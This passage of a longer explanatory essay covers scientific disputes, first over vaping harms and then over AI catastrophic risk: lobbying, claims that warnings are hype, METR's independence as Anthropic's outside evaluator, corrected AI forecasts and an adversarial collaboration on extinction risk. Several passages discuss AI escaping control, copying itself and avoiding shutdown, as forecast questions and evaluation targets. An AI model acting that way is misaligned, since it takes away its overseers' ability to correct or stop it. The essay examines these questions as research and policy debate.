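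The estimate that e-cigarettes are 95% less harmful than smoking came largely from a 2014 exercise in which twelve experts scored nicotine products for harm. They acknowledged that they lacked hard evidence for most of the products. The evidence that e-cigarettes are less harmful is much stronger than the evidence for the 95% figure. In 2018 the US National Academies found conclusive evidence that smokers who switch completely to e-cigarettes take in less of many toxic substances.

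American public opinion has moved away from this evidence. In a national survey, the share of adults who thought e-cigarettes were less harmful than cigarettes fell from 17.6% in 2018 to 11.4% in 2020, while the share who thought they were more harmful rose from 6.8% to 28.3%. Campaigners contributed to this shift, but so did a 2019 outbreak of lung injuries that put more than 2,800 Americans in hospital and killed at least 68. Investigators traced the outbreak mainly to an additive in illicit cannabis vapes, but early official warnings had covered vaping in general.

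In 2021 fifteen past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, the field's main scientific society, published a paper on e-cigarettes in the *American Journal of Public Health*. They argued that concern for teenagers had crowded out attention to the benefits for adult smokers. They had good evidence of these benefits. In a British trial of 886 smokers, 18% of those who received e-cigarettes had stopped smoking a year later, compared with 9.9% of those who received nicotine patches, gum or similar products. They still wanted to protect teenagers, for example by restricting sales of flavoured e-cigarettes to adult-only shops.

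### The heart-attack study

Stanton Glantz, one of the best-known scientists on the cautious side, had helped expose the tobacco industry's campaign against the cancer agency's study. In 2019 he and Dharma Bhatta reported in the *Journal of the American Heart Association* that people who vaped every day had about twice the odds of having had a heart attack. Brad Rodu, a professor at the University of Louisville, examined the same government survey and complained that many of the heart attacks had happened before the people started vaping.

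The journal's reviewers had asked about this before publication, but the editors hadn't made sure the authors dealt with it properly. The editors now asked for a new analysis. The authors did not supply one by the deadline, saying they no longer had access to the data, and the journal retracted the paper in February 2020. Glantz said the journal had given in to pressure from e-cigarette interests. Rodu's research had received tobacco industry money, which was a good reason to check his claim, but his funding did not affect the dates recorded in the survey.

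Motivated reasoning alone does not explain the error. Researchers often mistake the order of events in surveys that collect all their data at once, and supporters of vaping make mistakes too. But a scientist who already believed that e-cigarettes damage the heart had less reason to be surprised by the result and check the dates.

### The case for caution

People who still urge caution have serious arguments. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, and few people have vaped for that long. Many vapers also keep smoking, which removes much of the benefit. In the British trial, 80% of those who stopped smoking with e-cigarettes were still vaping after a year. The tobacco industry had also sold filtered and "light" cigarettes as safer when they weren't, and in 2018 the parent company of Philip Morris USA paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul, then the leading American e-cigarette company. Someone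 who lived through the earlier deception could reasonably start with Ruth's low opinion of industry evidence.

The effect on teenagers is the hardest part of the dispute. In 2019, 27.5% of American high school students had vaped in the past month, and several studies found that teenagers who vape are more likely to start smoking later. Supporters of e-cigarettes reply, much as Fisher did about smoking and lung cancer, that a hidden factor may explain the link, since the same sort of teenager may be drawn to both vaping and smoking. The objection is stronger here than in Fisher's case because the link is weaker and an appetite for risk is an obvious possible cause of both habits. By 2024, vaping among high school students had fallen to 7.8% and smoking to 1.7%, so it is unlikely that vaping had created a large new generation of smokers.

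The two sides could agree on all these facts and still disagree about policy. Suppose vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking. One smoker who switches to vaping offsets the harm to 19 new vapers. If vaping does 30% of the harm, one switch offsets the harm to only about two new vapers. If it does 5% but one new vaper in ten goes on to smoke because of it, one switch offsets the harm to between six and seven. Someone who thinks harm to a child matters more than harm to an adult would lower all three numbers.

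### When opponents correct each other

The complaint about the heart-attack study succeeded under conditions much like Wikipedia's. Rodu and Glantz didn't have to trust each other, because they could use the same data, neither could change the answer, and a journal had the power to act. Nobody had comparable power over what the public heard about vaping, so each side could keep addressing its own supporters without answering the other.

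Excluding opponents removes some scrutiny, even when their past conduct justifies excluding them. Several medical journals refuse research funded by the tobacco industry. The rule is understandable given the industry's record on secondhand smoke, and it probably keeps out some manufactured doubt. But it also leaves fewer people with a reason to look for errors that exaggerate the danger. A journal could partly make up for this by publishing the data behind its papers and answering any specific complaint about them, whoever sends it.

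## The organized camps in the dispute over AI risk

AI companies disagree about whether their products could cause a catastrophe, unlike the manufacturers in the vaping dispute, who were clearly on one side. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns that AI could wipe out humanity, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, calls this nonsense. Other critics think the warnings are a way of marketing AI.

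### Who wants what, and who pays

Some campaigners want governments to stop or slow the development of the most capable AI. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder and president co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in an open letter it organized in March 2023. Many people in this camp come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money.

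Philanthropists pay for much of this work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that its main donors are also investors in Anthropic. So even the charitable money is not entirely separate from the industry.

The election money comes from two networks of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The table draws on *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

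| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic; Amodei personally ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

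Anthropic gave its millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

The people who dismiss talk of extinction as hype are mostly academics, journalists and digital-rights groups. Like many opponents of regulation, they doubt the warnings, but they often want more regulation, aimed at harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The dispute therefore has at least three sides, and you can't infer what laws someone wants from what they think about extinction.

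### The midterm elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan cites. The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores, a state legislator, had co-written an AI safety law. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had defeated its target without getting a winner who opposed his position. (Sledge puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, somewhat less than the total of about $23 million in the table.)

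Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future had started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

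This is weak evidence of what voters think about the risk of extinction from AI. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day, and the observers Sledge interviewed thought the industry had underestimated public anger about data centres and jobs. It is even weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is, because the super PACs were trying to change who writes the law, and an election result need not change any expert's estimate of the risk.

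### Baum's forecast and the tobacco comparison

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether AI companies would borrow the tobacco industry's strategy. He distinguished scepticism aimed at understanding superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) from scepticism promoted for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right. At the time he found only hints of the second kind. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and only two of 45 projects working on general-purpose AI dismissed concerns about its dangers.

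Baum expected such a campaign to work well if it came. Scientists outside the tobacco industry had assessed the danger of tobacco, but many AI experts would lose money or freedom if governments restricted AI. Companies could also draw on many sincere sceptics, because computer scientists had seen earlier predictions about AI fail. Some AI companies control the platforms where people get their news. The uncertainty would also be unusually hard to resolve, because nobody can study a superintelligence before it exists.

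Baum was right that AI companies' executives and investors would spend heavily against regulation. The comparison with tobacco is much weaker on the science. Hammond could count lung cancer deaths among matched smokers and nonsmokers, but nobody has a comparable record for human extinction. People can reasonably disagree about the danger, so anyone who compares today's sceptics to cigarette companies is assuming that the danger has already been established.

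The strongest evidence against the cigarette companies was that their own people privately accepted what the companies publicly denied. No documents have come to light showing that AI companies did the same about extinction risk. OpenAI looks a little inconsistent, because in September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed finding ways to pace AI development, while Brockman was a major donor to Leading the Future. But these are two people, and someone can think AI is very dangerous and still prefer one national law to fifty state ones.

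Many AI developers, unlike cigarette makers, announce the danger themselves, which makes it hard to know which lesson to take from tobacco. The lesson that we should find out what insiders really believe favours people who are worried about AI, while the lesson that we should distrust whatever a company says about its own product favours those who suspect hype. Baum also noted that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental records.

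### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. Cigarette makers asked for more research into present harms, while AI executives direct attention to future ones. This focus on the future makes today's harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they are building.

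Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. Official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's words and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril also points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story was working than that they had a secret plan.

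The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits others. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so officials had a new reason to worry about powerful AI, whatever the companies wanted. An executive who sincerely fears AI might also keep building it if he thinks a less careful rival would otherwise overtake him. That reasoning is convenient for him, but its convenience doesn't prove he is lying.

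In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* magazine, Ball makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone lying. He thinks technology companies have spent years promoting their founders as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best how dangerous it is. Ball objects to this framing, so arguing about whether the risk is 1% or 10% doesn't answer him.

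The fullest reply is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on 15 October 2026. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control, so he is not neutral. He makes three arguments, one of which is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. He also lists people who left AI companies to warn about the danger, some of whom gave up or risked millions of dollars in shares.

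Alexander's second argument is that the executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In a 2017 interview, while employed at OpenAI, he said he worked mainly on safety and hoped competing organizations would cooperate. Alexander's third argument is that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

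The second argument is the best of the three, because Amodei could hardly have invented a fear in 2013 to promote a company he founded in 2021. The first needs qualification. Alexander says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who now campaign about its dangers, was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. His resignation still helps Alexander's case, since he gave up a job to speak more freely. The group whose authority Ball questions also includes academics who study AI.

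Alexander's evidence counts heavily against the claim that executives made up the danger. It counts less against Kayser-Bril's milder version, because a sincere warning can also be good for business. It also doesn't show whether the fear is justified, since Fisher was probably sincere about smoking and was still wrong.

The hype argument can't settle that question either. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence, and a listener should return to her earlier view rather than conclude that AI is safe. She would need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, and much of that evidence is inside the company.

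### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. The posts had 173 million views by late September. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton said on British television that this was "not unreasonable".

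That month Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging companies to coordinate and slow down. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the search for ways to pace development, as more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had in July.

Opponents responded with posts calling people worried about AI "doomers", woke or members of a cult. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's message in favour of "Americanism, not effective altruism".

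The most detailed study of the backlash is by a party to the dispute, Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Posts in all nine categories spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm, or to groups such as Leading the Future.

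This shows that people connected to the industry took part, but not that they organized the backlash or that it would have been small without them. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the study can't measure their share of the whole conversation. A post with 173 million views would also be expected to produce a sudden spike, with or without coordination. He found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, including some on the left. One of his nine categories was the argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, which is an ordinary policy position, not a smear. A similar count of posts by safety groups would have been useful for comparison, especially since Johnston acknowledges that many of those groups are well funded too.

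### Is METR independent?

One target of the backlash was METR, a nonprofit with about 35 employees that tests the abilities of advanced AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. Amodei had named it as an example of the evaluators he had in mind. Some critics called METR part of a cult, which can't be checked, but others named specific relationships that could bias its work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that METR had investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he had joined after the investigation ended.

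The most thorough complaint came on 16 September from SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges first cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving.

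Gyges adds that about 35 people can't keep track of a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. A bank, by contrast, can't send away its examiner, who works for the government.

These last two points are the strongest, because they would hold even if everyone at METR were impartial. The point about the RAND money is weaker, because Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended it for METR all along but admits to having no proof. Gyges also calls Amodei's comparison with bank regulators a "malicious lie", but nothing in the complaint supports that, and the comparison could just be a bad one.

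A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access like that of its own employees. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

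These terms address part of the complaint. The right to comment on redactions is valuable because readers learn that something is missing, whereas the pump regulator doesn't know whether the company has a report. But the terms don't make METR larger or give it a legal right to stay. Anthropic also said evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, which is in some tension with METR's free use of the models.

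METR had already disagreed with Anthropic, which suggests that it does not simply do what the company wants. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about the risk from AI that automates AI research, and said it expected the company to revise the report. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

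Outsiders still can't check much of METR's work. On the same day in November, METR published a separate study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a much broader right than the one it had announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

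METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. On 4 December Anthropic refused, saying the missing material could help its competitors. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted for the company that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

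*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funding and careers of people in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, later worked for a philanthropic group, and now runs one of the member organizations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the forum's standard for independence. Bak-Coleman says the standard does not cover an evaluator's recent employment at the company being evaluated, past consulting or pending job offers, and that it allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He is not a sympathetic reviewer, since he dismisses talk of extinction as a "crank" idea, but the forum could fix most of these gaps by rewriting a few clauses.

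Finding a more independent evaluator would be difficult, because the people who understand these systems mostly know one another. Staying outside the companies has costs as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. (Apollo wants to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

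Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Gentzkow and Kamenica's example gives the idea some support, because companies that could test each other's drugs both wanted to reveal what they found. But a company that won't show its evidence to a parliamentary committee is unlikely to show it to a competitor.

### Two corrections to AI forecasts

Critics have also corrected mistakes in published forecasts about AI, including two well-documented cases from 2025. In one, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked its panel what percentage of the panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, but the institute reported this as the average expert seeing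 a 23% chance of rapid progress.

In November 2025, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out that the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, though only the second is giving the probability of rapid progress. A pseudonymous blogger called titotal took up the point and helped persuade the institute, which had rewritten the passage to match the question by 2 December. The experts' answers stayed the same, but the passage no longer led readers to mistake them for probabilities of rapid progress.

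The same forum user also objected that even the "slow" scenario was very ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some experts thought the scenario had already arrived. The institute agreed to make the "best match" wording clearer. A year later, the programming part of that scenario no longer looks ambitious.

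titotal had published a more technical critique in June 2025, of the model behind *AI 2027*. The model estimated when AI would outperform the best human programmers, partly by extending the trend in the length of the tasks AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. titotal objected that such a curve shoots up to infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts.

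In a simplified example, the first doubling takes five months and the target is a task that takes a person a month of work, or about 167 hours.

| Longest task AI can do now | Time to target if every doubling takes five months | Time to target if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| One second | 96 months | 43 months |

The weaker AI starts out 3,600 times worse, and it arrives almost five years later if doubling is steady but only 16 months later if doubling accelerates. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption about acceleration, and much less on the data about present abilities than a reader would expect. titotal also found that a graph the *AI 2027* team had publicized did not show the curve their model used.

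Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. He defended the acceleration, arguing that an AI able to finish a one-year project would need few new skills to finish a two-year one. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how skills work that the trend line cannot confirm. In December 2025 the team released a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had, mostly because they assumed that AI would speed up AI research less in the meantime.

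These corrections don't show that the original forecast was too early, because a faulty model can give roughly the right answer. METR's finding about the pace of work at Anthropic is also a reason to take forecasts of fast progress seriously.

Neither critic belonged to an opposition movement. Both repeatedly expressed doubts about the forecasts, but they wrote on a site run by and for effective altruists, the community many of the forecasters came from. They were closer to Nic Lewis checking the ocean-heat paper than to Leading the Future. They could read the survey questions or run the published code, and the forecasters had reason to reply because many of their own readers were following the exchange. If a super PAC had found the same errors, the forecasters might have been slower to admit them.

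## Structured disagreement and what it has shown about AI risk

Since the 1960s, scientists have tried to design procedures for the same kind of exchange between people who distrust each other. Hardly anyone has used one of these, the science court, but researchers have tried another, adversarial collaboration, on AI risk.

### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed a way to separate the factual part of a dispute over technology from the political part. Scientists on each side would argue their case and cross-examine one another. Scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the answer would act as judges and publish their view of the facts without recommending a policy.

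A presidential task force under Kantrowitz worked out the details in 1976. Each side would list its factual claims, and the other side would accept or challenge them. A hearing would then cover only the claims still in dispute. The surgeon general's committee on smoking had followed some of the same principles.

The science court came closest to being tested in Minnesota in 1977, when the governor proposed one to examine the health effects of a high-voltage power line. Farmers fighting the line also wanted the court to consider whether the state needed the line. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the utilities finished building it.

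The farmers had good reason to be wary. They would have lost a strong public argument if the court had found the line harmless, and no finding about health could have resolved their complaint that the line crossed their land for the benefit of distant cities. Critics of the science court also feared that officials would treat the opinion of a few judges as final. And the judges could rule only on existing evidence, which is limited for questions such as the effects of very small doses.

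### How adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents produce new evidence together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did the most to promote the method. He and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about why people often judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Barbara Mellers acted as their arbiter, and in 2001 the three published their results with a suggested procedure. Its main steps were:

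1. A scientist who wants to attack a rival's paper proposes a joint study instead. If the differences are deep, the two choose an arbiter they both trust.
2. They design a test together. Each tries to name a result that would change their mind, at least a little, and says how they would explain a result they did not expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. They accept in advance that the first study will not settle the matter, and each side may propose another. (People tend to think of new objections when they dislike a result.)
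4. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other drops out.
5. They write a joint paper, with room for each side to give its own interpretation.

Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what their results meant. An earlier project by Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had gone better. In the 1980s they had conflicting evidence on whether people work harder towards goals they help to set. When they designed experiments together, they found that their results had differed mostly because Latham had given people a reason for the goals he assigned, while Erez had simply announced hers.

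Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most had found the work harder than usual and thought the results were better. They rarely gave up their original theories, but many gained a clearer idea of when each side was right. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

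Opponents sometimes move closer together. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The researchers used language models to sort out the competing claims and suggest experiments, which the researchers then refined. After two experiments, both camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

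### Eight weeks of argument about AI

No experiment can test whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about the risk to debate their forecasts. It first tried this in a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, mostly over a year or two. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

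Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly understood the case for worrying, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in full, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

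Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for the study, and its staff recommended people for the concerned group. That doesn't make the group's arguments wrong, but the group's 25% starting estimate represents one community's view and is far above the 3% chance of extinction that AI specialists gave in the tournament.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated in an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, in which each person had to summarize the other's views. Moderators stepped in when the discussion became combative.

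| Estimated risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates hardly changed as a group, with the median rising slightly and the mean falling. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments seem to have had little influence. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they were reassured by how governments and the public were responding to AI. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought a non-catastrophic AI takeover was more likely, and one gave no reason.

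### Looking for a crux

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Nearly all the questions have answers due by 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with an invented example. A concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. These must average back to her present estimate:

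0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged 22%, she would already expect to become less worried, so she should lower her estimate now. By the researchers' measure, learning the answer to this question would be about 5% as informative as learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The best real question was at least this informative for half of the concerned participants, and about twice as informative for half of the sceptics.

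The same arithmetic limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%, because the average of her possible future estimates would then be higher than 0.1%.

The best question for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. The median sceptic said such a finding would raise the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%.

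One typical pair started 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned member would raise their estimate much more than the other. If METR didn't find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Even though this question was the best crux, its answer would reduce the disagreement by an average of about one point, or 5%.

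Other questions would have pushed the two groups further apart. Each side mostly trusted people like themselves. If at least three of five prominent AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

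Participants also disagreed about how to interpret some evidence. Ten thought that world output growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would be a sign of higher risk. Eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, since it would suggest that people could control very powerful AI, and four thought it would make no difference.

These conditional estimates were sometimes unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants gave a median risk of 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the researchers asked them to spend about an hour on the question, the median was 17%.

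### Near agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Chance that AI causes one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
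| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

*Medians, which need not add up.*

Both groups thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median estimate was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics thought important tasks would still need people and robots would improve more slowly than software.

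This agreement is easy to exaggerate. Part of it comes from including harms much milder than extinction, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead. The groups still disagreed about the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, which the concerned put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. Even so, many of the sceptics did not think AI was safe, and one wrote that a 1% risk was high.

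The deeper disagreement was about how to reason. Many sceptics thought a long series of things would have to go wrong for AI to wipe out humanity, while some concerned participants thought a long series of things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. The risk of extinction is therefore about 3% if extinction requires all five steps, but about 97% if survival does. Someone's assumption about which outcome requires every step can affect their estimate more than their beliefs about any particular step.

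### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
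| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Each result alone favours the specialists' expectations by between two and four to one. The combined ratio is probably much closer to that than to the figure of about 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent.

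The specialists' advantage disappeared when the researchers scored all the questions together. Specialists had also expected faster progress in climate technology, and were wrong. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change.

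The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks were also all close to zero. This is partly to be expected, because ordinary scoring hardly tests estimates of rare events. Under a common method that penalizes the square of the error, saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01 to a forecaster's average penalty. Saying 1% when the true chance is 0.01% adds only about 0.0001, even though it exaggerates the danger a hundredfold.

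The results weaken one of the sceptics' arguments, that dangerous AI will take longer to build than the specialists think. But much of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would want and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics test can't show either. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't.

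### What the failure to agree shows

By the end of the 2023 project, each side could summarize the other's case well, which is good evidence that their disagreement about AI risk was not simply due to unfamiliarity with each other's arguments. The project also suggests that lobbying did not create the disagreement. No super PAC backed the participants, and after weeks of moderated discussion their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

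The participants trusted different people and kinds of argument, much as Ruth and Tom trusted different laboratories. Honest people who start far apart may need a great deal of evidence before they agree, and eight weeks of discussion gave the participants few new facts. Their continued disagreement therefore doesn't show that they were judging the evidence by whether they liked the conclusion.

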